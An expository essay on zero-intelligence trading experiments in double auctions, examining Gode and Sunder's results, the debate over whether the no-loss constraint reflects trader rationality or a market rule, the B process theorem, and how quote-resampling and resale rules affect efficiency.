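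Gode and Sunder ran the market 500 times at various ceilings. When the market rejected every quote above the ceiling, efficiency fell from about 91% with no effective ceiling to about 55.5% with a ceiling of 0.4. The buyer who valued the unit at 1 kept bidding over the whole range from 0 to 1, so the market rejected 60% of that buyer's bids. It rejected none from the rival, who valued the unit at 0.4, so the rival made 2.5 valid bids for every one from the higher-value buyer. If the unit went to whoever made the first valid bid, the rival would get it 71% of the time and efficiency would be 29% + 0.4 × 71%, or 57%, close to the simulated result.

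They then changed the rule so that the market lowered any bid above the ceiling to the ceiling instead of rejecting it. Efficiency stayed at about 91% for every ceiling down to 0.4. The traders and the way they drew their bids were the same in both versions, so the rule alone accounts for a difference of more than 35 percentage points.

A person in the place of the buyer at 1 would soon notice the rejections and start bidding at or just below the ceiling. In the experiments with people that Gode and Sunder sought to explain, efficiency stayed close to 100% under ceilings of this kind, and once prices had settled, a ceiling had no effect. But those experiments had fewer damaging extra-marginal units, so they are not a clean comparison. A bad rule can clearly ruin the allocation among traders who ignore it, but it probably does much less harm when traders can adapt.

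### Who trades first

The five-unit market from the first section, with buyers at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 and sellers at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, has rivals of several different values. Suppose that each unit belongs to a separate ZI-C trader and that all ten traders quote a price before the market matches the best bid with the best ask. If nothing crosses, they all quote again. If the highest permitted price is 11, the sellers are a mirror image of the buyers, so it is enough to follow one side:

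| Buyer's value | Average bid | Chance of making the highest bid | Chance of making the first trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 51% | 58% |
| 8 | 4 | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 3 | 14% | 10% |
| 4 | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.02% |

The buyer at 10 usually goes first, though none of these buyers is trying to, because a fifth of that buyer's bids are above 8, where nobody else can bid. The last column is more lopsided than the one before it because the highest bid must also meet an ask, and a low bid seldom does.

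One of the two extra-marginal buyers makes the first trade about 1.2% of the time, and one of the two extra-marginal sellers does so about as often. These buyers never bid above 4 and these sellers never ask below 7, so they cannot trade with each other. Together, these cases make up about one first trade in forty. If every buyer had an equal chance of trading first, the first buyer would be extra-marginal 40% of the time.

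When the highest-value buyers and lowest-cost sellers trade first, the buyers at 4 and 2 have nobody left to buy from. Tubaro notes that economists call this order of trading a Marshallian path, after Alfred Marshall, whose account of markets allowed for successive bargains at different prices. Random traders tend to follow this order but don't always do so, which is one reason their efficiency is usually slightly below 100%.

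### Public quotes

Sunder writes that showing traders the current bids and asks raises efficiency, because intra-marginal traders can outbid or undercut their extra-marginal rivals sooner. If a rival has bid 0.5, a buyer with value 1 who ignores that bid and picks a random price between 0 and 1 will beat it only half the time. If the buyer instead picks a random price between 0.5 and 1, the first bid will beat the rival's.

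The ZI-C traders of 1993 ignored the display, but they still benefited because the market kept the best quote in force. The reconstruction of the 81% floor relies on this rule. Once the buyer with value 1 has bid more than b, the bid stands and keeps every rival out until the seller's ask comes down to it. If all quotes lapsed after each round, a good bid that met no ask would be lost, and the same calculation would give a floor of 79%. In a market with more than one unit, the outcome also depends on what happens to the standing quotes after a trade, which the single-unit model leaves out.

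### Matching in batches or continuously

Price priority can only rank the bids that have arrived. If the seller takes the first bid, a single rival gets the unit half the time. If the seller waits for both bids and takes the higher, a rival with a value of 0.5 gets it only a quarter of the time. Sunder points out that with n rivals, selling to the first bidder gives the unit to one of them with probability n/(n + 1), which is no better than having no market at all.

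For the same reason, a synchronised double auction tends to be more efficient than a continuous one. In a continuous auction, a rival whose bid meets the ask gets the unit at once, even if the buyer with value 1 was about to bid more. In the market with a single rival at 0.4, efficiency was about 91% in the continuous simulation, compared with 94% in a direct calculation for synchronised rounds.

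The gap is wider with very many rivals, because their best bid soon reaches b and stays there. If the market picks traders at random, the seller and the buyer with value 1 are equally likely to act next. A rival displaces that buyer if the seller asks less than b before the buyer bids more than b. The probability of this is b, rather than b² ÷ (1 − b + b²), so the expected loss returns to b × (1 − b) and the floor returns to 75%. By this reckoning, continuous matching can cancel all the improvement in the floor that came from letting the seller ask.

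Batching may also help traders who do not bid at random. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) compares several market designs with language models as traders. It reports that call markets, which collect quotes and then match them together, captured 88.6% of the possible surplus, against 71.5% for continuous double auctions. The two designs produced similar numbers of trades, 2.55 and 2.42 per period, compared with an efficient number of three. Missed trades alone are therefore unlikely to explain the gap, and displacement is a plausible cause of the rest.

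Continuous auctions are faster than batch auctions because each trade reveals a price at once, whereas in a batch auction everyone has to wait. Sunder and Ladley both describe the choice between the two as a trade-off between allocative efficiency and how quickly a market discovers prices.

Present-day proposals for batch auctions on stock exchanges are meant instead to reduce wasteful competition over speed between professional traders. *Minimalist Market Design* (2024) explains that continuous trading lets the fastest firms profit from price differences that last for milliseconds, so firms spend heavily on speed. Matching orders in frequent batches, each lasting a fraction of a second, would make most of that spending pointless. This argument would hold even if no extra-marginal unit ever traded.

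Evidence from real markets on batch trading is mixed. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) cites an analysis of Germany's continuous electricity market, which found that frequent batches would reduce trading volume but bring prices closer to fundamental value. It also cites Zhang and Ibikunle, who found that batches of less than a second reduced the cost of trading against better-informed parties but widened the relative gap between bids and asks.

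*Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) adds that batching has its own drawbacks, because everyone must wait for the batch to clear, including traders who lose a lot by waiting, and nobody can be sure that an order will go through. Gode and Sunder's measure of allocative efficiency does not count losses from waiting, so a synchronised auction can score higher on it and still leave impatient traders worse off.

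## Does the no-loss constraint belong to the market or to the trader?

Gode and Sunder counted the no-loss constraint as part of the market because they reasoned that traders who made losses could not settle their accounts. The economists Steven Gjerstad and Jason Shachat think this is a mistake. Their best-known statement of the objection circulated from 2007 and was published in 2021, but they had already made the central argument in *The Edgeworth exchange formulation of bargaining models and market experiments* (2002).

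Gjerstad and Shachat object partly because so many economists have accepted the label. They counted 569 citations of the 1993 article by April 2021, and quote several prominent authors who describe the traders as random bidders subject only to a budget constraint. If that description is wrong, economists have been citing evidence about traders as evidence about market rules.

### What a market can check

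Suppose a buyer brings an amount of money M to the market, values a unit at v and bids b. Gjerstad and Shachat split the no-loss constraint into two parts:

b ≤ M (the buyer does not bid more money than they have)

M ≤ v (the buyer does not have more money than the unit is worth to them)

Together these imply b ≤ v, which is the rule that ZI-C buyers follow.

The first part is an ordinary budget constraint. Market organisers have a good reason to impose it, since a buyer who bids more than M may be unable to pay. They can enforce it by requiring a deposit. But they have no reason to care whether buyers have brought more money than the unit is worth to them, and no way to find out. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that enforcing the second part would take interrogations, searches and the confiscation of surplus cash. Even then, buyers could evade it by lying about their values.

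The 1993 results already show what a budget constraint achieves alone. ZI-U buyers never bid more than 200, so if each of them had 200 in cash, they could afford every bid they made, and efficiency in Market 4 would still be 48.8%.

A budget constraint can prevent the efficient trade. Suppose a seller has a cost of 45. One buyer values the unit at 60 but has only 40 to spend, and another values it at 50 and has 100 to spend. Only the second buyer can pay enough, so the surplus is 5 instead of 15. The no-loss constraint would allow either buyer to trade.

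Some experiments separate a subject's budget from the value they place on the good. Tubaro cites one from 1987 by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, who let subjects bid above their values. Each subject started with a cash balance, which rose with gains and fell with losses, and the experimenters excluded anyone whose balance fell to zero. A subject could therefore make several losing purchases before the budget constraint had any effect.

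### The proof

Gjerstad and Shachat argue that the no-loss constraint is really individual rationality. They take the definition from the game theorists Luce and Raiffa: an individually rational trader attempts only trades that leave them at least as well off as before. To apply it, they redescribe the experiment as an exchange economy, in which people start with stocks of money and goods and swap them. A buyer's utility, which is a numerical measure of how well off the buyer is, equals their money plus the value of their units:

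utility = x + r(y)

Here x is the buyer's money and r(y) is the total value of y units to the buyer. Gjerstad and Shachat also include a constant, which doesn't affect the argument.

Take a buyer who has 100 and values one unit at 60. Before trading, the buyer's utility is 100. After buying the unit at a price of b, the buyer has 100 − b in money and a unit worth 60, so utility is 160 − b. The purchase leaves the buyer no worse off if:

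160 − b ≥ 100, which means b ≤ 60

| Price | Money left | Utility after buying | Can the buyer pay? | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 110 | Yes | +10 |
| 60 | 40 | 100 | Yes | 0 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | Yes | −20 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 | Yes | −40 |
| 120 | – | – | No | – |

A budget constraint permits the first four purchases, while the no-loss constraint permits only the first two.

The same holds in general. A buyer who starts with money x₀ and values the unit at v is no worse off buying at b when x₀ − b + v ≥ x₀, which simplifies to b ≤ v. A seller with cost c is no worse off selling at a when x₀ + a − c ≥ x₀, or a ≥ c. These are exactly the limits on ZI-C traders' bids and asks.

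The cancellation is the most convincing part of the argument. If the buyer in the table had 1,000 instead of 100, the budget limit would rise to 1,000 but the no-loss limit would still be 60. The no-loss limit is therefore not a budget limit, because it doesn't depend on how much money the buyer has.

The two limits are the same if the buyer happens to bring exactly 60. Gjerstad and Shachat accept that either description then fits the behaviour, but they reject the budget interpretation because a buyer's money need not equal the value they place on the good.

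They also conclude that ZI-C traders seek profits, contrary to what Gode and Sunder wrote. The proof does not establish this, because individual rationality allows trades that leave a trader as well off as before. ZI-C traders avoid losses, but they do nothing to make a profit more likely or larger.

### Better off without maximising

Tubaro takes a position between the two sides. She agrees that the constraint is not a budget constraint and that it involves some rationality, but she describes ZI-C traders as improving their utility without maximising it. (More precisely, they never reduce it.)

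Tubaro finds a precedent in Jules Dupuit, a French engineer who wrote in the 1840s about the value of public works. Dupuit's consumers would never pay more for something than it was worth to them, but they would accept any price below that, even one far above the cost of production. A demand curve for such people shows the highest prices they would accept, not the quantities that would maximise their utility at each price. Tubaro argues that Smith used supply and demand curves in the same way in his 1962 experiments, where the number on each person's card limited what they could pay or accept.

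To connect their exchange economy with the experiment, Gjerstad and Shachat prove that a buyer with enough money who maximises the utility function above will have the demand curve that the experimenter assigned. Tubaro objects that the proof assumes perfectly rational traders, when the question was how rational ZI-C traders are.

The objection is fair against that part of the argument, but the proof that the constraint is individual rationality does not depend on that part. The calculation for the buyer with 100 compares two amounts, 160 − b and 100. It doesn't require the buyer to find the best price or quantity, and anyone who accepts that a unit worth 60 adds 60 to the buyer's position can do it. Gjerstad and Shachat need maximisation to recover the demand curve, but not to show that b ≤ v means the buyer is no worse off. Tubaro's account of ZI-C behaviour is therefore compatible with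 their main result, and it describes the traders better than the phrase "seek profits" does.

### Buying the most valuable unit first

Tubaro finds a second behavioural assumption in the rule that traders had to trade their best units first. Duffy had already noted that double auction rules do not require this order. Tubaro argues that following it takes some rationality, because people have to rank their needs and satisfy the most important ones first.

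She illustrates this with Dupuit's example of a household that buys water. The first two hectolitres, for personal needs, are worth at least 50 francs each. The next two, for scrubbing the house, are worth 20 each, and six more for the garden are worth 10 each. Another ten, for topping up a pond, are worth 5 each, and the last 80, for a fountain, are worth 1 each. At a price of 1 franc, the household buys all 100 hectolitres. If a tax raises the price to 5 francs, it gives up the fountain and buys 20. A household that kept the fountain running and went without drinking water would be irrational, but it would not break any rule of the market.

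Becker's impulsive households can make mistakes of this kind, because his argument requires only that demand slopes downwards on average across many households. Any one household may buy more of a good when its price rises. Gode and Sunder's ordering rule is a stronger assumption, because it gives every trader an orderly demand or supply curve.

The no-loss constraint matters much more to the result than the ordering rule does. Tubaro writes that in 1993 Gode and Sunder reported high efficiency and price convergence even when each trader could trade only one unit, which leaves no order to impose. In Gode and Sunder's 2003 simulations, separating the units lowered efficiency, which suggests that the ordering rule has some effect. But the large differences in the 1993 table are between traders with and without the no-loss constraint.

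An auction is no better able to enforce the ordering rule than the no-loss constraint. If the household bids 15 francs for a hectolitre of water, the auctioneer cannot tell whether the water is for the garden or the fountain. The surplus depends on how the household uses the water after the auction.

### An earlier theorem on random trade

Eighteen years before Gode and Sunder's article, Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975), in *A Stochastic Decentralized Resource Allocation Process*, had proved a general result about random trade. They called their trading procedure the B process, because it involves bidding. In outline, it works like this:

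1. Each participant proposes a trade at random, choosing only from trades that are possible for them and would not leave them worse off.
2. If some of the proposals are compatible, so that the amounts some people give up match the amounts others receive, those trades take place.
3. Everyone starts again from their new holdings.

Under suitable conditions, the process converges to a Pareto optimal allocation, where nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. In the markets described so far, utility is money plus the value of the goods, and money can change hands freely, so a Pareto optimal allocation is one that maximises the surplus.

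Two features of the process produce the result. Nobody accepts a loss, so no trade undoes the gains from an earlier one. And random proposals will sooner or later include a good trade. For divisible goods, Hurwicz and colleagues show that in every round there is at least some fixed probability γ of landing close to an optimal allocation, wherever the participants currently are. The probability of never having done so after t rounds is therefore at most:

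(1 − γ)ᵗ

If γ is only 1%, this is 37% after 100 rounds, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. Gjerstad and Shachat report that the process reaches an optimal allocation in finite time when goods are indivisible, like the units in a market experiment.

One condition of the theorem is that there are no externalities, meaning that each person's trades and production affect other people only through the goods they exchange. For divisible goods, Hurwicz and colleagues also require that the set of feasible trades is bounded and that preferences are continuous, so that a tiny change in someone's holdings doesn't cause a jump in how well off they are. The random bids must also have some chance of falling in every region of the possible trades.

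The least obvious condition, called openness, requires the trades that would improve a non-optimal allocation to cover a region with some width, because a random bid has no chance of hitting a single point. In pure exchange, where nobody produces anything, openness holds if preferences are continuous and people always prefer more of each good to less.

Hurwicz and colleagues give an example where a related condition fails. One trader owns a unit of a good and should give half of it to the other trader. A second good exists in principle, but neither trader has any. The first trader can give up some of the first good only in a trade that involves exactly none of the second. Each random bid specifies an amount of both goods, and the probability that the second amount is exactly zero is zero, so the two traders can bid forever without making a deal that would help them both.

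The theorem does not require convexity, a standard assumption that rules out increasing returns in production. The process can therefore reach an optimal allocation in some economies where competitive prices do not.

Gjerstad and Shachat treat Gode and Sunder's market as a special case of the B process. In their 2021 article, they write that the 1993 results establish that individual rationality is necessary and sufficient for a Pareto optimal allocation. In their 2002 paper, they compare the B process with the double auction more carefully and identify two differences.

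First, the B process allows resale, which Gode and Sunder's auction forbids, so the theorem cannot guarantee 100% efficiency in the auction.

The second is that traders in the auction exchange one unit at a time. Suppose a seller owns a pair of candlesticks and would lose 8 by giving up one but only 9 by giving up both, because a single candlestick is worth little to the seller. A buyer values each at 5. Selling one would create a loss of 3, but selling both would create a gain of 1. The sale of both doesn't happen in an auction for single units, but it eventually happens in the B process, which allows contracts for any quantity. Gjerstad and Shachat give a similar example.

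The claim that individual rationality is necessary and sufficient is therefore too strong. Individual rationality is not sufficient under every set of rules, since the five trades that produced 33% efficiency in the first section were all individually rational. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that it is not sufficient even in a continuous double auction if traders keep their old quotes after each trade. It isn't strictly necessary either, because a trade that loses money for one side can still add to the surplus.

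But the theorem does weaken Gode and Sunder's claim in another way. The B process gives no priority to high bids or low asks, and random traders still reach an optimal allocation because they refuse losses, can trade again and have enough time. Price priority is a way to get most of the surplus quickly when resale is impossible, but avoiding losses is important in both settings.

### Is it a settlement constraint after all?

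Sunder argued in 2023 that the no-loss condition is so weak that it is almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose. This is true of some markets. If a laboratory buyer starts with no money and agrees to pay 80 for a unit that the experimenter will redeem for 60, the buyer will be 20 short. A seller who agrees to accept 50 for a unit that costs 70 to produce will also be 20 short.

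Gjerstad and Shachat reply that a seller can settle a sale at any price, because the seller already owns the unit. That is true of someone selling a painting they own, but not of a producer with no cash. Sunder notes that sellers in his trading course incurred their costs only if they sold, so they were more like producers. If traders have no money of their own and must balance their accounts after every trade, a settlement rule and the no-loss constraint have the same effect.

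A settlement rule permits a loss-making trade if the trader has other money to cover the loss, including profit from an earlier trade. Suppose a buyer values a first unit at 90 and a second at 60, and buys the first for 50. The profit of 40 lets the buyer pay up to 100 for the second unit and still settle, but a ZI-C buyer would never bid more than 60 for it. A settlement rule could reproduce ZI-C behaviour only if the market treated each unit as a separate account and ignored everything else the trader owned.

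Gjerstad and Shachat raise a similar problem about buyers who want several units. If the budget is the sum of a buyer's values, 150 in this example, the buyer could bid well above 90 for the first unit, much as a ZI-U trader might. Getting the 1993 results requires a separate limit on each unit, which a budget doesn't impose.

In his chapter, Sunder also concedes much of his critics' argument. In explaining how the rules of an auction raise efficiency, he assumes that traders are free to refuse offers and "have the judgment to avoid losses". He writes that freedom to refuse would not help if buyers did not know not to pay more than a good is worth to them. This judgment, though very simple, belongs to the traders. Sunder ends by suggesting that the "weak pursuit of self-interest" may be enough for an efficient allocation, which is much closer to Gjerstad and Shachat's view than the "individual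 irrationality" of the 1993 abstract.

His answer therefore shows that the rationality involved is very slight, far less than economists usually assume when they explain why markets are efficient, but it does not show that the market supplies that rationality. By 1997, Gode and Sunder were claiming that the rules cause high efficiency "when individuals remain within the confines of these rules". That claim is easier to defend, as long as we don't count the no-loss constraint among the rules that an auction can impose on its own.

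### Who could enforce it?

The auction itself is the least plausible enforcer of the no-loss constraint. An exchange can see bids and deposits, so it can reject a bid that the buyer cannot pay for. It can also hold traders to limits they have declared, as stock exchanges do with limit orders, which are instructions to buy at or below a stated price or to sell at or above one. But the trader chooses the limit, and if a buyer who values a unit at 60 submits a limit of 80, the exchange cannot tell that this is a mistake.

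Experimental software can enforce the constraint because the experimenter assigned the values. Tubaro compares Gode and Sunder to a central authority with perfect information, which can block any bid above a buyer's value. Ordinary markets have no such authority, and she adds that one that interfered with people's choices this way would conflict with the idea of a free market.

Blocking bad bids also differs slightly from having traders who never make them. Suppose a seller with a cost of 0 accepts the first valid bid, and two buyers value the unit at 1 and 0.4. If both are ZI-C traders and are equally likely to bid first, each gets the unit half the time and expected efficiency is 70%. Now suppose both buyers bid at random between 0 and 1, and the software rejects any bid above the buyer's value. It rejects 60% of the lower-value buyer's bids and none of the higher-value buyer's, so the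 higher-value buyer gets the unit 71% of the time. Expected efficiency rises to 83%, even though every valid bid respects the same limits in both versions.

Outside the laboratory, a principal can limit what an agent pays, much as the experimenter does. A company that values a machine at 60 can tell its purchasing agent not to pay more and check the receipt afterwards. The agent does not need to know what the machine is for or why the limit is 60. The company could also give the agent exactly 60 in cash, and then an ordinary check that buyers can pay would enforce the no-loss constraint.

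Gjerstad and Shachat overlooked this case when they wrote that M ≤ v could not be part of any conceivable free market. The constraint is natural when one person trades with another's money. But that doesn't make it a rule of the market, because the company had to work out its value and then choose to hand over no more than that. The cash method also fails for an agent who has several purchases to make and could overspend on the first, and for an agent who is selling and needs a minimum price.

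If nobody else enforces the constraint, traders have to enforce it themselves by knowing roughly what a unit is worth to them and refusing worse terms. Markets can encourage this, since people who keep making losses eventually run out of money. Tubaro points out that such incentives work only on traders who can respond to them and perhaps learn from them, and a ZI-U program can do neither.

### When the trader is a program

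Gode and Sunder decided that their ZI-C trader, a computer program, should not trade at a loss, and they wrote that limit into its code. The program therefore needed no judgment of its own to avoid losses.

The dispute is partly about what counts as the trader. Gode and Sunder are right that the trader has no meaningful intelligence if it is the program alone, but if it includes the program's owner, Gjerstad and Shachat are right that someone has made an individually rational choice. Their view is more useful for explaining a real market, because the owner bears the losses and can change the code.

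Hard-coding a limit does make it more reliable. A human agent may exceed a limit through carelessness or in the heat of bidding. A program that checks every bid against a fixed limit before sending it will not do so unless the code has a fault, even if its behaviour is otherwise as erratic as a ZI-C trader's.

An exchange could go further and require every program to register a limit, then reject any bid that exceeded it. This would make obeying the limit a market rule, but the exchange would still depend on owners to register the right number. An owner who values a unit at 60 could register 200, and the program could then bid like a ZI-U trader. Owners normally wouldn't do this because they don't want to lose money.

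The price limit that prevents a loss can also change. In the 1993 experiment, the experimenters assigned fixed values and costs. Tubaro stresses that in an economy with many markets, what people will pay for one good depends on the prices of others. She cites Alfred Marshall's example of a failed coffee harvest raising the price people will pay for tea.

Suppose an owner sets a program's limit at 60 and the value of the unit then falls to 45. If the program keeps bidding random whole numbers from 1 to 60, a quarter of its bids will be above the new value. If the value instead rises to 80, the program will miss every profitable purchase at a price from 61 to 79. The program stays within its limit in both cases, but it satisfies the no-loss constraint only while someone keeps that limit up to date.

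## Which unstated conditions does the result need?

One simplification in Gode and Sunder's auction was that every trade cancelled all other bids and asks. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, showed that the market's efficiency depends heavily on this choice. After each trade, everyone who has quoted but not traded must quote again, and a ZI-C trader does so by drawing a new random price. LiCalzi and colleagues call this full resampling and compared it with no resampling, leaving the traders' behaviour unchanged.

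### One chance to quote

The simulated markets had 200 traders, who could each buy or sell one unit. Each trader was equally likely to be a buyer or a seller, and values and costs were random numbers between 0 and 1. Traders arrived one at a time in random order. With full resampling, each trade emptied the book and put everyone who had not yet traded into a new queue. With no resampling, quotes stayed on the book until they traded, so each trader quoted only once. Either way, the market closed when the queue ran out.

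Over 500 runs of each version, efficiency averaged 91.0% with full resampling and 49.7% without it. The worst run with full resampling (75.9%) was more efficient than the best run without it (68.4%).

The equilibrium price in these markets is about 0.5, so a buyer who values a unit at 0.9 ought to trade. Without resampling, this buyer can easily fail to:

1. The buyer's only bid is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Even a seller with a cost of 0.1 asks 0.55 on average, and the two quotes cross only 40% of the time, although the trade would be worth 0.8.
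2. Suppose the bid is 0.2. It goes on the book below any better bids, and it can trade only once those bids have gone.
3. It then needs a seller who asks 0.2 or less. Sellers with costs above 0.2 never do, and a seller with a cost of 0.1 does so one time in nine.
4. The buyer cannot raise the bid. When the queue runs out, the buyer has nothing.

A short calculation gives a sense of the scale. Suppose the market collected one random quote from every trader and matched them all at a price of 0.5. Half the buyers have values above 0.5, but a buyer with value v bids above 0.5 with probability 1 − 0.5/v, which is only one half even for a buyer at 1. Averaged over all buyers, the share who bid enough is:

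∫ (1 − 0.5/v) dv, from v = 0.5 to v = 1, which is about 15%

These buyers tend to have high values, so the market would capture a larger share of the surplus than of the trades, but still only 39%. The continuous auction reaches 50% because its trades can happen at different prices. At a single price of 0.5, a bid of 0.7 can trade with an ask of 0.3, while a bid of 0.4 and an ask of 0.6 go unfilled. In a continuous auction, if the quotes arrive in the right order, the bid of 0.4 can trade with the ask of 0.3 and the bid of 0.7 with the ask of 0.6.

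LiCalzi and colleagues also split the lost surplus into two parts and repeated the comparison in smaller and larger markets:

| Traders | Resampling | Efficiency | Lost because intra-marginal traders did not trade | Lost because extra-marginal traders did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Full | 73.5% | 24.1% | 2.5% |
| 40 | None | 44.1% | 54.8% | 1.1% |
| 200 | Full | 91.0% | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| 200 | None | 49.7% | 49.5% | 0.8% |
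| 1,000 | Full | 95.0% | 1.2% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | None | 51.7% | 47.7% | 0.6% |

(A displacement counts partly in each of the last two columns. If a seller with a cost of 0.6 takes a sale from a seller with a cost of 0.3, the market loses 0.3, of which 0.2 appears in the first column and 0.1 in the second.)

Adding traders hardly helps without resampling, because each trader still gets only one quote. With full resampling, a market of 200 traders cancelled about 18 quotes per trade. An efficient market of that size makes about 50 trades, so the rule gave each trader four or five extra chances to quote. Gode and Sunder had shown in 1997 that repeated rounds reduce missed trades. The new finding was that many of those rounds in the 1993 auction came from its quote-cancellation rule, and that a large market loses nearly half its surplus without them.

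Full resampling increases the loss from extra-marginal trades, because emptying the book removes the standing quotes that help keep extra-marginal traders out. The loss was about four times as large with full resampling as without it, and the gap between the best bid and the best ask averaged 0.327 rather than 0.152.

The rule for ending the session matters too. Gode and Sunder's programs had 30 seconds to trade, and if the whole queue quoted without a trade, the market cleared the book and started another queue. LiCalzi and colleagues instead ended the session when a queue produced no trade. They consider the effect of this stricter rule negligible, but that is hard to reconcile with their results for 40 traders. Even full resampling captured only 73.5% of the surplus in those markets, and missed trades caused most of the loss. Gode and Sunder's 1993 markets had only 12 traders, though each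 could hold several units. The extra queues probably contributed a good deal to the 98.7% efficiency of the 1993 markets.

The version without resampling both kept old quotes and stopped traders from revising them, so its results don't show that keeping quotes is harmful in itself. Most exchanges keep quotes but let traders cancel them and try again. Ladley describes simulations by Bollerslev and Domowitz, also from 1993, in which ZI-C traders used an order book that kept up to six quotes after a trade. As the book grew, prices became less volatile and orders traded sooner. Duffy notes that many experiments with people clear the book after each trade, but people can usually quote again whenever they like. The 2011 ZI-C traders could not, so whether they could quote again depended on the clearing rule.

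The earlier article *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* (2008) found that learning improves efficiency sharply without resampling and reduces it slightly with resampling. A plausible explanation is that a trader with many quotes will eventually hit on an acceptable price by chance, while a trader with only one has to choose it well. Gode and Sunder's claim that learning is unnecessary therefore applies to auctions in which traders can fail often and with little consequence. The article also found that the continuous double auction was more efficient than other sequential designs whether or not traders resampled, so the format has some advantage that does not come from resampling.

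### Clearing only part of the book

Cancelling every quote after every trade would annoy real traders, who would have to keep checking whether their orders were still active. LiCalzi and colleagues therefore looked for milder rules that worked equally well.

The first alternative clears the whole book after a trade with probability π. With 200 traders, average efficiency was above 90% for any π of at least 0.7. It peaked at 91.1% when π was 0.95, which is not statistically different from the result of clearing the book after every trade. With 1,000 traders, efficiency reached 93% with a π of only 0.2. A market of that size makes about 250 trades, so the book is still cleared about 50 times. A market of 40 traders makes only about ten trades, and efficiency was highest when the book was cleared after every one.

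Their other rule cancels only the quotes that are far from the latest price. After a trade at price p, the market keeps quotes inside this band:

from γp to γp + (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how narrow the band is. If γ is 0.85 and the last trade was at 0.5, the market keeps quotes from 0.425 to 0.575. A bid of 0.2 from a buyer who values the unit at 0.9 falls outside the band, so that buyer can bid again. A bid of 0.45 stays on the book and keeps out buyers who value the unit at less than 0.45. The price band gives new chances to the traders who most need them and keeps the quotes that offer the most protection. With 200 traders, its best average efficiency was 92.3%, slightly better than any version of random clearing.

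### Traders' protection

The price band made a larger difference to who got the surplus. Gode and Sunder had measured this with profit dispersion, which treats a windfall and a shortfall alike. LiCalzi and colleagues introduced a measure that counts only the shortfalls. They define a trader's competitive share as the profit the trader would make at the equilibrium price p*. An extra-marginal trader's share is zero. A trader who deals at a worse price than p* realises only part of the share, and one who deals at a better price realises all of it but gets no credit for the excess:

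share realised by a buyer = v − (the higher of p and p*)

share realised by a seller = (the lower of p and p*) − c

Traders' protection is the total realised share of all intra-marginal traders divided by their total competitive share. Traders who fail to trade realise nothing.

In the three trades used earlier to illustrate profit dispersion, the equilibrium price was 5.50 and the actual prices were 2, 7 and 5.50. The buyer at 10, who paid 2, realised the full equilibrium profit of 4.50, but the seller at 1 realised only 1 out of 4.50. The buyer at 8, who paid 7, realised 1 out of 2.50, and the seller at 3 realised all 2.50. The last pair realised their full 0.50 each. Together the traders realised 10 out of 15, so traders' protection was 67% in a market that was 100% efficient.

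With 200 traders, the rules compared as follows:

| After each trade, the market | Efficiency at the best setting | Traders' protection at the best setting |
|---|---|---|
| keeps all quotes | 49.7% | 43.1% |
| clears the book | 91.0% | 70.9% |
| clears the book with probability π | 91.1% (π = 0.95) | 71.8% (π = 0.70) |
| cancels quotes outside the price band | 92.3% (γ = 0.85) | 77.4% (γ = 0.75) |

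Efficiency minus protection is the part of the possible surplus that went to traders beyond their competitive shares. With full resampling this was 20%, so Gode and Sunder's rule produced a large surplus but distributed a good deal of it by luck. The price band did better on both measures, though traders chose their prices the same way.

This result supports Gode and Sunder's general claim about rules more strongly than their own 1993 comparison does, because both the traders and their no-loss constraint stayed the same here. It also makes it harder to assign the double auction a single level of efficiency, since two markets that both fit the textbook definition differed by 41 percentage points. LiCalzi and colleagues say that their figures are lower bounds and that only experiments with people could show whether the price band would work better in practice.

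### Units that leave the market

The range of prices narrows during each period of the 1993 auction because traded units leave the market. Duffy describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues that replaced each unit as soon as it traded, and the ZI-C traders' prices then scattered at random and never settled. In Rasooly's *Competitive equilibrium and the double auction*, which studied human traders, prices could end up far from equilibrium when the distribution of values stayed the same. The problem was less severe when traders left without being replaced.

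Given the theorem on unlimited retrading, the ban on resale seems to make Gode and Sunder's result harder to achieve, as long as people judge a purchase by what the unit is worth to them. If they could resell, they might instead buy a unit they have no use for because they expect someone else to pay more, so allowing resale isn't sure to help.

Sherstyuk, Phankitnirundorn and Roberts (2020), in *Randomized Double Auctions*, observed how people trade when they can both buy and sell. In each period, 8 to 12 students received a random number of units of a fictitious good. A student's first unit was worth 275, the second 225 and so on down to 25 for the sixth, and any further units were worth nothing. Students with few units should buy and those with many should sell, but everyone could do both throughout each two-minute period.

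Suppose a student with five units buys a unit for 130 from a student with four, hoping to resell it for 150. The seller gives up a unit worth 125 and gains 5. If the period ends before the buyer resells it, the buyer has a sixth unit worth 25 and loses 105. The trade has reduced the surplus by 100. A ZI-C trader in the buyer's position would never have bid more than 25.

Efficiency among inexperienced students averaged 65% over the first ten periods and 78% over the next ten. They made nearly three times as many trades as they needed to capture all the gains. Across all 3,012 trades in the experiment, 55% increased the surplus, 33% left it unchanged and 12% reduced it. Resale was most common among students who had little to gain from ordinary trade. It made up 60% of trades for those who already held the average number of units, compared with just over 20% for students who had clear reasons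 to buy or sell.

Resale also shifted profits. Students who should have been sellers earned 35 experimental dollars per period instead of the equilibrium 59, while students who should have earned nothing made about 8. Traders can therefore go unprotected even when a period's closing price is close to equilibrium, as it usually was in these markets.

The effect on efficiency depended on the size of the possible gains. In 14 periods with very small possible gains and more trades than in equilibrium, average efficiency was −8%. The possible gains in such periods averaged only about 45 experimental dollars, so one or two bad trades could wipe them out. Where the possible gains were larger, periods with heavy trading were more efficient than periods with light trading. Sherstyuk and colleagues suggest that people were using resale to correct earlier mistakes, which is how resale is supposed to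 work under the theorem.

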